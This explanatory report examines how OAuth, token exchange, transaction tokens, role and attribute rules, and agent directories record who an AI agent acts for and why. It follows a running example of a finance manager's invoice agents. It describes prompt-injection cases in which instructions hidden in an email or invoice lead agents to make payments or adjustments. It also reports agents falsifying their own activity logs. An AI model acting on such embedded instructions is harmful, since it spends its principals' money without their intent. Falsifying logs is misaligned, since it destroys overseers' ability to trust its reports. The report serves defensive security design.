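# Purpose and delegation records in access control for AI agents

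## What an access-control record says and what it leaves out

Access control is the part of computer security that decides which people and programs may use which data and functions. Engineers designed most of it for human users and for programs with fixed behaviour. Companies now also give access to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose the steps of a task and carry them out by calling tools and services. Access-control records usually identify an account, an action and a time. They seldom show why someone set the agent up, what work it was doing when it acted, or how it received its authority from a person.

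*Practical Principles for Computer Security* (Lampson, 2006) presents the basic model of access control as a path from a principal to a resource. The principal is the person, organisation or program that the system treats as the source of a request. A guard in front of the resource authenticates the principal, which means establishing who is asking, and then authorizes the request, which means checking whether the rules allow it. An entry goes into an audit log. The paper's sample rules have columns for the principal, the operation and the object, but none for the reason. In one row, Jones may perform the operation "pay invoice 432" on Account Q34. The omission does little harm with a human clerk, because Jones presumably knows the reason and an auditor can ask.

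The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) doesn't require audit logs to record the reason for an event either. In its catalogue of security controls, the control on audit records lists six things that each record must establish: the type of event, when it happened, where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. Organisations may add other fields, including one for the reason.

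Purpose does appear elsewhere in the catalogue, in the control on accounts, which requires organisations to grant access partly on the basis of "intended system usage" and to notify account managers when an account is no longer needed. Organisations should therefore consider purpose when an account opens and when the need for it ends, but the log entries in between need not mention it. As an optional safeguard, organisations can disable accounts that have expired, lost their user or gone unused for a set period. The account of an agent that runs on a schedule never goes unused, so the safeguard works there only if someone set an expiry date or kept track of the owner.

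### Dana and her two agents

Suppose Dana, a finance manager, creates Agent A to reconcile her company's third-quarter invoices and post adjustments under $500. Agent A finds it needs supplier records held by another company, so it starts Agent B to look them up.

OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access to software, lets Dana give Agent A access without sharing her password. With her password, Agent A would have all the access she has, and she could cut it off only by changing the password for everyone who used it. In the version that *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) sets out, Agent A asks for authorization, usually through an authorization server, which decides what access to grant. Dana signs in to that server and approves the request. Agent A receives proof of her approval and exchanges it for an access token, a credential that stands for a particular kind and duration of access. It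 presents the token to the ledger, which is the resource server, meaning that it holds the data or function and checks the token before acting. Some tokens carry their information in named fields, called claims, while others are only a reference that the server looks up.

The token describes the access mostly through scopes, short text labels such as "files.read". Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a survey of 89 sources, that a scope doesn't specify a task or a particular set of documents, and includes no instruction to expire when the work is done. This matters less for an ordinary program, whose code already fixes what it will do with the access, than for an agent, which is given a goal and decides how to reach it. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) give the example of an assistant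 that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, but sending them discloses them to another party, and permission to read the records doesn't settle whether the assistant may do that.

### Acting for someone and acting as someone

Agent A can use Dana's authority at the ledger through impersonation or delegation, and the choice determines what the log can show. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a later standard in the OAuth family by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines both. Under impersonation, Agent A holds a credential that identifies Dana, so the ledger cannot distinguish her from the agent, and the log entry reads "Dana posted an adjustment of $420". Under delegation, Agent A keeps its own identity and acts on Dana's behalf, typically with a token that names them both, so the entry can read "Agent A, for Dana". The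 standard allows impersonation to be limited to a narrow scope, a set period or even a single use, but the log still cannot show whether Dana or her software acted.

The delegation chain is the ordered record of who passed authority to whom, back to the first grant. Here it runs from Dana to Agent A to Agent B. It is good practice to narrow the authority at each step, which security engineers call attenuation. Agent B needs only to read supplier records, so Agent A should pass on that permission but not its own power to post adjustments.

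The chain often breaks. Surapani and colleagues describe how an agent may give its helper only a partial description of the task. The helper then calls a service with a credential that identifies the software but not the user, so the other company would receive a valid request from a known program with no sign of Dana. The researchers call this the attribution gap, and cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They suggest that, if the figure is representative, accountability is missing in roughly three-quarters of deployments. That seems too strong, because an organisation that can trace agents everywhere except in one system would still be in the other 72%.

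### The confused deputy

A valid credential can still serve the wrong party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write to its system directory, which held both its usage statistics and the billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission and let it overwrite the bills. The compiler had both its own authority and the user's, but, as Hardy put it, "had no way of expressing" which one applied to each file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the billing file, and had none.

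Surapani and colleagues trace the same failure through a workflow much like Dana's. A user authorizes an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent hands the job to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only restriction, so the payment service receives a valid credential and pays. The service can authenticate its caller but cannot determine that a stranger's email triggered the request.

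Capabilities would stop this if the sub-agent held only a reference to the inbox. They would not stop Agent A from posting, for a bad reason, a $420 adjustment that it is authorized to post. Tighter permissions prevent many agent failures, probably including the worst, but some failures could be detected only with a record of purpose.

### Three things called purpose

People use the word "purpose" for at least three things, and any of them can change while the permissions stay exactly as they were.

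The creation purpose is the reason someone set the agent up. Dana created Agent A to close the third-quarter books. Suppose she moves to another department in November, and her successor finds the agent, sees that it has ledger access, and uses it for travel expenses without changing its permissions. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that an agent "stores the instruction, not the purpose", and keeps running after its creator has moved on. The paper cites a survey in which 82% of organisations found agents running that nobody had approved, while only one in five had a process for retiring them. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and the paper advises treating the numbers as rough. It proposes that each agent have a named owner who writes down its purpose in one line. That line would limit the agent's permissions, and the agent would shut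 off on a fixed date unless someone had extended it.

The task is the specific work the agent is doing now. Agent A may finish the reconciliation on Tuesday but hold a token that lasts until Friday. Surapani and colleagues note that a token can also run out partway through the work, and the agent then gets fresh authorization without anyone reconstructing what the access was for. Helpers make this harder to manage because a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed the plan, which Zhou and Zhang count among the basic difficulties of the field. For example, if Dana drops one supplier from the exercise, Agent B may keep querying that supplier's records.

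An access-control record also leaves out the reason for a single action. Agent A posts two adjustments of $420. It posts the first to correct a freight charge that the supplier billed twice, and the second because it is following an instruction embedded in an invoice. Both are under $500, and their log entries differ only in the time and the invoice number. Recording the creation purpose and the task would not separate the good adjustment from the bad one, because those are also the same for both. An investigator would need to know what led the agent to make each adjustment.

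### Whether a better record would help

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, gives the most exact statement of what ordinary logs lack. A yes-or-no question can be answered from a record only if some procedure can derive the answer from the record's contents. One of Janssen's questions is whether delegated authority was valid when the agent used it, which depends on whether someone had granted the authority, whether anyone had since revoked it, whether it covered the action, and whether it was in force at that moment. A log of only actions, times and permit decisions doesn't include that history. Two different histories can therefore leave identical logs, and analyzing the logs cannot show which one occurred. The argument rests on definitions and looks sound within that scope. Janssen also planned an experiment in which panels of experts would try to answer such questions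 from less and more detailed records, but reported no results.

Even Janssen's four conditions leave out purpose, so Dana's grant could still meet all four a month after the reconciliation ended.

The first difficulty with adding a purpose field is deciding who fills it in. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case where the agent's own log contains three emails, but the mail gateway, which a different team runs, has a record of four. The gateway's entry establishes that the fourth email was sent, but not whether anyone authorized it, and agents often record their own approvals too. A purpose that Agent A wrote for itself would deserve no more trust than the log with the missing email. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the system that monitors an agent, never the agent itself, to record what the agent did. They report that agents under evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 falsified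 their own activity logs.

A server would also have difficulty enforcing a purpose field. Dana can understand "Reconcile third-quarter invoices," but a ledger cannot test a posting against it. Surapani and colleagues find no widely adopted vocabulary for expressing approved purposes in a form that resource servers can enforce. They add that a log containing full tasks and retrieved personal data would itself be a valuable target for thieves. An unenforced purpose would not have blocked the second adjustment, but it would still help an investigator, or a manager deciding which agents to switch off, and that may be enough to justify a one-line entry.

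### Five questions

Some researchers already want access-control records to include more than the traditional columns. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats delegation to an agent as a kind of contract, which should define who may act for whom, under what constraints and "for what purposes". Each case below ends with short answers to the same five questions.

1. Which software is acting? An answer has to pick out Agent A itself. The name of the platform that runs it, or of an account that a dozen agents share, is not enough.
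2. For whom is it acting? Here that means Dana, or an identifier that leads to her.
3. What may it do, and to which resource? "Post adjustments under $500 to the ledger" is a full answer, and "ledger access" is about half of one.
4. Through what chain did its authority come? For Agent B the record should run back through Agent A to Dana, with the limits that applied at each step.
5. Why was the agent created, and is that task still live? Dana can write down the first part once, on the day she sets the agent up. The second part changes, so some person or system has to keep it current.

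## OAuth: scopes, detailed requests and the record of who is acting

OAuth comes first because most later cases extend it or compete with it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, issued OAuth 2.0 in 2012. Extensions since then let a request describe access in detail and a token identify the software that is acting. An IETF working group also drafted a field for a request's purpose and later renamed it "scope".

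### How Agent A gets its token

Suppose Dana's company runs its own authorization server and has registered Agent A there as a client, OAuth's word for software that requests access. In the most common form of the protocol, the grant takes five steps.

1. Agent A sends Dana's browser to the authorization server. The request contains Agent A's client identifier, a return address and the scopes it wants, here "invoices.read" and "adjustments.write".
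2. Dana signs in. The server shows her a consent screen that describes the access in words, and she approves it.
3. The server sends her browser back to Agent A with an authorization code, a string that works once and expires within minutes.
4. Agent A sends the code directly to the server, proves its own identity and receives an access token.
5. Agent A presents the token to the ledger with each request. The ledger checks that the token is genuine and current, and that its scopes cover the request.

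Using an intermediate code keeps the token out of the browser, and anyone who copies the code still lacks Agent A's credentials. In OAuth 2.1, a consolidated revision, Agent A also sends a fingerprint of a secret in the first step and the secret itself in the fourth, so only the software that began the process can finish it.

OAuth 2.0 leaves the contents of the token to the implementer. Many servers issue a JSON Web Token, which is a signed set of named fields. Agent A's might look like this:

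```json
{
  "iss": "company-authorization-server",
  "aud": "company-ledger",
  "sub": "dana",
  "client_id": "agent-a",
  "scope": "invoices.read adjustments.write",
  "iat": 1791277200,
  "exp": 1791280800
}
```

The first two fields identify the server that issued the token and the ledger that should accept it. The "sub" field, short for subject, identifies Dana. The last two are times in seconds since the start of 1970, and they make the token valid for one hour from 09:00 UTC on Tuesday 6 October 2026.

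Dana and Agent A both appear here, so even a basic grant can produce a log entry with both names if the ledger copies both fields. But a client identifier may not refer to one particular agent. In the IETF minutes of November 2025, one participant said that the identifier seems to refer to a family of software rather than an individual copy. Another agreed that this is usually so, and a third recalled that the working group had deliberately taken no position. If the finance department runs a dozen agents from one vendor under one identifier, "client_id" alone can't identify which of the twelve acted.

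### What "invoices.read" covers

The scope "invoices.read" specifies an operation and a kind of record, so the ledger can use it to refuse a request to delete an invoice or open the payroll. The scope cannot restrict Agent A to third-quarter invoices, and "adjustments.write" does not limit adjustments to $500.

OAuth accepts almost any string as a scope, so a company may invent narrower labels, such as "adjustments.write.under500". But someone has to program the ledger to enforce each one, and covering every combination of 40 suppliers, four quarters and three spending limits would take 480 labels. Another company's server wouldn't recognize any of them. Fletcher, an identity architect who co-wrote the draft that once had a purpose field, noted on the OAuth mailing list in 2025 that the original standards never defined what a scope means. Deployments therefore use scopes in many different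 ways, some much finer-grained than others.

### Writing down the $500 limit

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) gives clients an alternative to the label. The client sends a list of JSON objects, each describing one kind of access. Dana's limit could look like this:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "ledger_adjustment",
      "locations": ["company-ledger"],
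      "actions": ["read_invoice", "post_adjustment"],
      "period": "2026-Q3",
      "amount_below": { "currency": "USD", "value": "500.00" }
    }
  ]
}
```

Only the "type" field is required. The standard also defines a few common fields, including "locations" and "actions", and whoever defines a type can add more. Here, "period" and "amount_below" are custom fields for this ledger. The authorization server can show Dana these terms on the consent screen. Once she approves, it can put them in the token, and the ledger can check each posting against them.

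The server must reject a type it doesn't recognise, or an entry that departs from the type's definition. A misspelt "amount_below" should therefore produce an error, whereas software that skipped unfamiliar fields might grant the access with no limit. This strictness requires the two sides to agree on a definition beforehand, so Agent A cannot add a restriction that nobody has programmed.

Writing the limit as JSON also shows that Dana's instruction was incomplete. The entry caps each posting, so Agent A could make a $4,000 correction as ten postings of $400. To cap the total as well, the company would need another field and a ledger that keeps a running sum.

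The designer of a type could add a "purpose" field in the same way, but the standard's examples don't suggest that designers usually think of purpose as part of a permission. One example covers access to tax data, which a third party might want in order to judge someone's creditworthiness. The JSON identifies the taxpayer, the tax year, the permitted action and the number of days of access, but the credit check appears only in the explanatory text.

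### Naming Agent B

Agent B needs a token of its own to look up supplier records. Token Exchange, the standard by Jones and colleagues that defines impersonation and delegation, provides a way to get one. Agent B sends the authorization server two tokens. The subject token carries the authority it wants to use, in this case the token that Agent A already holds for Dana. The actor token establishes that the program asking is Agent B. If the server's policy allows the exchange, it issues a new token. Suppose that Agent A's token already named it as an actor, and that the other company accepts tokens from this server. The new token could contain:

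```json
{
  "aud": "supplier-records",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "suppliers.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-b",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-a" }
  }
}
```

The "act" field, short for actor, identifies the software using Dana's authority. The outermost entry is the current actor, Agent B, and the entry nested inside it is the previous one, Agent A. A third agent would add another layer around both. Another field, "may_act", can name in advance a program that may act for Dana, which gives the server a reason to refuse an exchange by any other program.

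Jones and colleagues require a resource server to base access decisions only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. They call the earlier actors, named in the nested entries, "informational only". If the supplier-records company learns that an attacker has taken over Agent A, it may not refuse Agent B's request on the ground that Agent A is listed as an earlier actor. The authorization server would have to stop the exchange before Agent B got its token. The rule does spare a resource server from judging software it has never dealt with, and an investigator could still use the nested names to find every lookup that began with Agent A.

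The entries also hold only the identity of each actor, and fields such as an expiry time have no meaning inside them. This token therefore cannot show that Agent A had permission to post adjustments under $500 and passed on only the right to read supplier records. Token Exchange also doesn't guarantee that the new token has a narrower scope, since it leaves the scope to the server's policy.

The authorization server writes the whole chain, and neither Agent A nor Agent B signs any of it. If the server makes a mistake or is compromised, the chain may be false, so some later proposals have each party sign its own step. The server may also omit "act" and return a token that names only Dana, in which case the exchange results in impersonation.

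### The case for delegation

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) argues that agents should act under delegated authority instead of impersonating users, because impersonation leaves gaps in accountability. It calls for agents to prove what authority they have received while remaining identifiable as separate from the person who gave it. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard built on OAuth.

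Ordinary software acts on clicks and completed forms, which record fairly clearly what the user asked for. An agent may instead receive a scanned invoice and a spoken instruction, and have to infer both the job and how much authority comes with it. Agent A could misread Dana's instruction and post an adjustment she never wanted, and under impersonation the log would show it as hers.

South finds that OAuth already works well when an agent operates inside one organisation while its user is present. It works less well across organisations, when work continues after the user has left, and when one agent serves several people with different permissions. Dana's exercise involves some of these conditions, because Agent B contacts another company and Agent A may work overnight. If the finance team shared Agent A through a chat channel, the token would also have only one "sub" field for several team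 members. Delegation tokens also don't help when an agent operates a browser that Dana has signed in to. As South notes, such an agent bypasses the interfaces that check tokens, so the ledger would register only her session.

*OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed naming the agent before any token is issued. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF and that lapses after six months unless renewed. This one expired in February 2026. In the ordinary grant, the consent screen identifies the registered client, which may be a general chat application that runs many agents. The draft adds a "requested_actor" field to the first request so that the server can show Dana which agent would act for her. The agent then authenticates itself when the application exchanges the code, and the resulting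 token names the agent under "act". Dana's approval and the later log entries would therefore refer to the same agent.

### How "purpose" became "scope"

A request to Dana's ledger may pass through several internal programs, such as a gateway, a fraud check and the database. If each one receives Agent A's access token, each could misuse it. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2025) proposes a second kind of token for use between these programs. The gateway exchanges the access token for a transaction token and passes that along instead. The new token covers one transaction and lasts only minutes (six in the paper's sample). It contains a unique transaction number, the person's identity and any details that must not change on the way. Because a dedicated service signs the token, a compromised program cannot change a $420 adjustment to $4,200 without the next program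 detecting it.

Version 06 of this draft, from July 2025, required every transaction token to have a "purp" field stating the transaction's purpose or intent. The field was deliberately separate from scope, because the scopes used for external clients were often too coarse to describe internal activity.

Tulshibagwale had already suggested separate fields for a request's originator and purpose almost two years earlier, according to *Meeting Notes 2023-09-29* (2023). Fletcher said that a purpose would be useful in writing policies and could reduce what a token permits. Fletcher also liked the idea of a name that nobody could confuse with OAuth's scope.

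A gateway handling a money transfer has to convey this to the service that issues the tokens, and the draft's editors needed a field for it. *Meeting on 1-12-2024* (2024) records their decision to send the value as "scope" in the request and store it as "purp" in the token. Joe DeCock, a reader of the draft, objected on the mailing list in June 2025. DeCock wrote that people outside the identity field already struggle with scopes, and that one word would now stand for two ideas the draft distinguished. DeCock wanted a separate purpose parameter in the request and a ban on scope in the token.

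Fletcher replied that the request format came from Token Exchange, which already had a scope parameter, and that there would be little reason to build on Token Exchange if the draft kept prohibiting existing parameters and adding new ones. When another reviewer, Dan Moore, asked in August whether "purp" was for people or machines to read, Fletcher answered that a program should be able to interpret it and use it in authorization decisions.

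The IETF minutes of 7 November 2025 list the renaming of "purp" to "scope" among the progress since July. Fletcher was still explaining "purp" after Moore's review of 14 August, so the editors probably made the change between then and the November minutes. Tulshibagwale and colleagues published it in version 07 on 24 January 2026. Neither the minutes nor the draft's list of changes gives a reason. The most likely one is consistency with Token Exchange, since the request and the token now use the same word. The change removed the mismatch DeCock had complained about, but the scope field, which DeCock wanted to ban, is now mandatory.

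The field still records purpose after being renamed from "purp" to "scope". In version 11, from July 2026, Tulshibagwale and colleagues (2026) call intent or purpose a key aspect of the information that the token carries. The scope field must capture the purpose of the particular transaction "as narrowly as possible". The sample tokens in versions 06 and 11 both describe an order for 100 Microsoft shares, with the value "trade.stocks" under "purp" in version 06 and under "scope" in version 11.

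That value suggests the renaming lost little. "trade.stocks" names a kind of operation and doesn't record why anyone wanted the shares. An equivalent value for Agent A would be "adjustments.post", which would be the same for the good $420 adjustment and the bad one. The field described the transaction more narrowly than an ordinary scope might, but it was never designed to hold Dana's reason for setting up the agent. The main loss is the explicit statement that scope and purpose are different. Version 11 probably won't prompt an engineer to record a reason, as version 06 might have.

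The merger also left implementers to work out how to compare scopes. Version 11 allows the internal scope to use a different vocabulary from the scope in the access token, but the issuing service must ensure that the internal scope is equal to or less than the access token's. DeCock had already found the phrase "equal or less than" unclear in 2025. The draft doesn't supply a table relating the two vocabularies, so a company needs its own to decide whether "adjustments.post" is less than "adjustments.write".

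Structured detail may be a better place than scope to describe the work. In May 2026, Dalal suggested putting the entries from Rich Authorization Requests into transaction tokens, arguing that they capture a business action much better than a scope does. Fletcher expected such an entry to fit inside "tctx", the part of the token that holds a transaction's fixed details, with each organisation defining the contents. Dana's $500 entry could then reach every program behind the ledger, along with a purpose if her company had defined a field for one. By August 2026, the working group had reached consensus on the *Transaction Tokens* draft and planned to submit it for the IETF's final review in December, according to the IETF's status page.

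### Adding the agent to a transaction token

A transaction token must identify the program that requested it. In the draft's sample, that program is the gateway, so the token would show the database behind Dana's ledger that the gateway requested it on Dana's behalf, but it might contain nothing about Agent A.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes two more fields. "Actor" identifies the agent performing the action, and "principal" identifies the person or system that initiated it. For the $420 adjustment, these would be Agent A and Dana, and both names would reach the last program in the sequence. An agent that acts autonomously may omit the principal. That is reasonable for software that works for nobody in particular, but an agent still running after its owner has lost interest in it would look the same.

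*OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), another Internet-Draft, describes a companion proposal, an alternative to Raut's design, that would standardise the "act" field across access tokens and transaction tokens. One agent might then appear under "act" in some systems and "actor" in others, making it harder to search two companies' logs for the same agent. Neither proposal makes the reason for an agent's work part of the agent's identity.

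### Whether a narrow grant is enough

A defender of OAuth could accept all this and still see no need for a purpose field, because a narrow enough permission leaves little room for misuse and one that expires quickly cannot outlast the task by much. Tulshibagwale and colleagues make the security part of this argument in version 11. They argue that a token for a single transaction follows the principle of least privilege, which holds that software should have only the access it needs. A thief who intercepts such a token can do less with it than with a longer-lived access token.

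The argument is persuasive for a single operation with known details. A 2026 draft submitted to the IETF describes a suitable procedure, in which a service responds to a sensitive request with a challenge, the authorization server obtains any approval it needs from a person or organisation, and the agent returns with a token for that one operation. Suppose Dana sees a proposed credit of $420 to a named supplier, checks it against the freight bill and approves it for the next five minutes. A separate field that reads "correct duplicate freight charge" would be of almost no use to the ledger, because Dana has already judged the reason and the token can't be used for anything else.

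Agent A's whole task is harder to divide, because the agent has to read the invoices before anyone can know which adjustments they need. Its first grant must therefore cover a range of records. The company could ask Dana to approve every posting, but South warns that users will face thousands of such requests and approve them by reflex, and that approving a flexible agent's actions in advance conflicts with least privilege. A company that wants narrow grants without constant interruptions has to let software approve most of them, and that software needs a description of the task to check them against.

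A short token lifetime also limits access only if the client stops getting new tokens. OAuth has refresh tokens, which let a client obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. Transaction tokens cannot be renewed that way, but an internal program can start a new transaction on a timer and request a token on behalf of a user who isn't there. A nightly job that kept running after Dana's reconciliation ended could still receive a correctly scoped six-minute token each night.

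Narrow grants also don't distinguish the two $420 adjustments, because a token that allows one posting of that amount to one supplier would allow either. Dana might catch the bad one if she read the invoice, but an automated check of only the amount, the supplier and the expiry time would approve both.

Even where narrow grants work, someone has to know the task to choose them. If Dana limits Agent A to third-quarter invoices because she is closing that quarter, the token records the limit but not the reason. One way to keep the reason is to store the approved task, which two 2026 proposals call a mission, and have later permissions refer to it.

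### OAuth's answers to the five questions

1. Which software is acting? The "client_id" field identifies a registered client, and "act" can identify an agent. Either one picks out Agent A only if the company has given it an identifier of its own.
2. For whom is it acting? The "sub" field normally leads to Dana, though it has room for only one person.
3. What may it do, and to which resource? A scope gives the operation and the kind of record. A Rich Authorization Requests entry can add the quarter and the $500 limit, if the ledger's operator has defined fields for them.
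4. Through what chain did its authority come? Nested "act" fields can list Agent B and Agent A under Dana's name. They leave out the limits at each step, and the authorization server may omit them altogether.
5. Why was the agent created, and is that task still live? None of these standards has a required field for either. Transaction Tokens describe the purpose of a single transaction under "scope", and an expiry time ends a token whether or not the task is finished.

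## Roles and company directories of agents

An OAuth server issues tokens, but the company still has to decide what each person or program may ask for. Many companies attach permissions to roles such as "accounts clerk" and give each employee the roles that match their job. A company that treats Agent A the same way has to choose a role for it and add the agent to a directory, the central list of accounts and the people responsible for them.

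### Agent A as an accounts clerk

Role-based access control works with three sets: users U, roles R and permissions P. A permission pairs an operation with an object, such as posting with ledger adjustments. The user assignment UA is a set of pairs (u, r) showing which users hold which roles. The permission assignment PA is a set of pairs (r, p) showing which permissions each role carries. The access rule is then:

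```
u may use p  ⟺  some role r has (u, r) in UA and (r, p) in PA
```

Giving 200 clerks 30 permissions each would take 6,000 entries if the company assigned them individually. With one role it takes 230, because 200 entries link the clerks to the role and 30 link the role to its permissions. When a clerk leaves, the company removes all 30 permissions by deleting the entry that links the clerk to the role.

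Suppose the clerk role carries five permissions: reading invoices, posting adjustments, issuing credit notes, exporting the ledger and editing suppliers' bank details. Agent A needs only the first two, and only for third-quarter invoices and amounts under $500. The role gives it all five, for every quarter and any amount. If an invoice contains the sentence "our bank details have changed", a human clerk will probably phone the supplier. Agent A might make the change without checking, and the ledger would allow it.

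Broad roles were a problem before agents. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, attributes the problem to old technology, poor set-up and permissions that pile up over time. It predicts that agents will make the problem worse, because an agent may try several routes to a goal and use unexpected data or tools.

The company could create a role for this one task, "Q3 invoice reconciliation under $500". The role's name would record the task, which an OAuth scope usually doesn't. But a company with 15 routine finance tasks, six subsidiaries and four quarters would need 360 such roles and would have to retire 90 of them every quarter. Engineers call this role explosion. Agents also accumulate roles. If Dana's successor gives Agent A a travel-expenses role, the agent keeps its ledger permissions until somebody removes the old role.

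### Rules that use attributes

Attribute-based access control replaces most of those roles with rules about attributes, which are facts about the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances. A rule for Agent A's kind of work might read:

```
permit post_adjustment if
    agent.job = "invoice-reconciliation"
    and invoice.subsidiary = agent.subsidiary
    and invoice.quarter = agent.assigned_quarter
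    and adjustment.amount < 500
    and today <= agent.end_date
```

This one rule covers all six subsidiaries and all four quarters, so the company needs about 15 rules instead of 360 roles. But someone still has to set the quarter and the end date for each agent, and if Dana enters 31 December for work that finishes in October, Agent A keeps its access for two more months. A rule can also check a stated purpose, as some health-record systems do.

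Software could maintain some of these attributes. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), lists Next Generation Access Control among the standards that might suit agents. This standard represents users, objects and attributes as one graph and lets events trigger changes to the policy. For example, when Dana's company closes its third-quarter books, the system could automatically remove Agent A's "assigned_quarter" attribute.

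Agents also have attributes that clerks lack. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) argues that ordinary account management assumes long-lived human accounts, whereas an agent may exist briefly, update itself and serve many users at once. It proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to facts such as the signature of its current code and model, with a new check at every critical operation. The ledger could then refuse Agent A if someone had replaced its model, even if its name and role had not changed.

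### What Microsoft's directory stores

Microsoft Entra ID is a directory that companies use to manage staff and software accounts, and Entra Agent ID extends it to agents. A company first creates a blueprint, the parent template for one or more agents. The blueprint holds the credentials, and OAuth permissions granted to it pass to all its agents. If Dana's company used one "finance agents" blueprint for Agent A and a travel-expenses agent, granting the blueprint access to the ledger would give both agents that access.

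The owner and sponsor fields name people. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* describes owners as technical administrators who manage an agent's configuration and operation. Sponsors are the business owners "accountable for the agent's purpose, lifecycle decisions, and access reviews". A blueprint must have a sponsor, but an owner is only recommended. Dana would be the natural sponsor for Agent A, and someone in IT would be its owner.

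Filled in for Agent A, the main fields might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Finance agents | Supplies credentials and shared permissions |
| Permissions | Read invoices, post adjustments | Determine what Agent A may do |
| Status | Enabled | Disabling the identity cuts off its access |
| Owner | An IT engineer | Determines who may reconfigure the agent |
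| Sponsor | Dana | None on a ledger request; tells reviewers whom to ask |
| Description | "Reconciles Q3 invoices" | None; a note for human readers |
| Publisher | The firm that built the agent | None on a ledger request; helps administrators judge the software |

A further field, the manager, applies only when an agent has its own user account. Microsoft classes owner, sponsor and manager as "metadata". These fields don't set the agent's permissions, and neither does its description. If Dana's successor changed the description to "Books travel", Agent A could still post adjustments. The directory requires an entry for the person who answers for the agent's purpose, but the purpose itself, if recorded at all, goes in an ordinary free-text description.

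This still gives a company much of what Rosenbacke and colleagues recommended: a named owner, a one-line purpose and a shut-off date. Instead of a fixed date, Microsoft has a policy, now in preview, based on inactivity. According to Entra Diff, an independent site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, the policy notifies owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. Like NIST's safeguard for unused accounts, it doesn't catch an agent that runs every night. The warning also goes to the owner, who may not know whether the reconciliation is finished, though Dana, the sponsor, would.

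An investigator can use the directory entry only after identifying the agent from the logs. Microsoft says the activity logs for Graph, its interface to company data, don't separate agents from other identities. They list an agent identity as an application and an agent's user account as a user. An investigator has to match those entries against the sign-in logs to learn that an agent was involved, and can then look up the sponsor. By December the directory entry may name Dana's successor, so the company also needs a history of sponsors to find out who was responsible for a posting in October.

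### Requiring a path back to a person

In a role-based system, Agent A's access doesn't depend on Dana's. If the company takes away her ledger permissions when she changes departments, the agent keeps its own. *Overlaying Governance*, published in June 2026, proposes a model in which an agent's access always depends on a person's.

The model builds on relation-based access control, which derives permissions from a graph of relationships. If Dana is a viewer of a folder, for instance, she may also view the documents inside it. The proposal adds agents, delegations and sessions to the graph, where a session represents an agent at work in some part of the organisation. Dana's case might need these entries:

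```
dana         may view        q3-invoices
agent-a      delegate of     dana         (until 31 October)
agent-b      delegate of     agent-a
session-1    run by          agent-a
session-1    active in       finance/q3
q3-invoices  belongs to      finance/q3
```

To decide who may view the invoices, the software first collects the people whom the company's existing rules allow. It then follows the delegations outward from those people to find every agent that acts for them, directly or through another agent. Separately, it finds the agents with an active session in the right part of the organisation. An agent gets access only if it appears in both groups:

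```
may view = permitted people ∪ (their delegates ∩ agents in scope)
```

Agent A passes the check. Agent B has a path back to Dana but no session in "finance/q3", so the software refuses it. If Dana loses her right to view the invoices, both agents fail the next check, even if nobody remembers that they exist. Her successor would have to delegate to Agent A again, which would add a new entry to the graph.

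Delegations in the model can also have conditions. The main example is an expiry time, but a company could add a condition such as "the Q3 books are still open" if a trusted system kept that fact up to date. If every request goes through the check, a malicious instruction inside an invoice would not give Agent A any more access, but it could still lead Agent A to post a bad $420 adjustment.

*Overlaying Governance* proves that adding agents to the graph leaves every person's access unchanged. It also proves that any agent that passes a check has an active session in the right scope and a valid chain of delegation from someone who holds the permission. This second proof guarantees only that some authorised person is at the start of the chain, which matters when people share an agent. Suppose Dana and a trainee both delegate to Agent A, and only Dana may see the payroll. The trainee asks the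 agent for a colleague's salary. If Agent A has a session open in the payroll's scope, the trainee's request passes the check because of Dana's delegation. This is a version of the confused deputy problem, and a company could avoid it by giving each person a separate agent.

The paper also measured speed. It loaded artificial companies modelled on Google Drive and Slack into OpenFGA, an open-source authorization engine, and ran 1,000 operations per scenario on one machine with 16 GB of memory. The largest Drive scenario had 1,000 users and about 786,000 relationships. Its median check took just under 7 milliseconds, 30% longer than without the agent relationships, while the mean more than doubled because some checks were much slower. The comparison may overstate how much the agent relationships slow checks, since the runs with agents included writes and the baseline runs did not.

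The added delay seems small enough for most business software. But the tests involved no working agents or attacks, so they don't show whether staff would keep the delegations accurate. The design also assumes one central trust domain, so it doesn't cover Agent B's lookup at another company unless both companies agree to share a graph or accept each other's records.

### Surveys of agent identity

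The survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata on tracing agents to human sponsors comes closest to measuring whether companies can answer the second of the five questions. Strata sells identity software, so it had a commercial interest in showing a gap.

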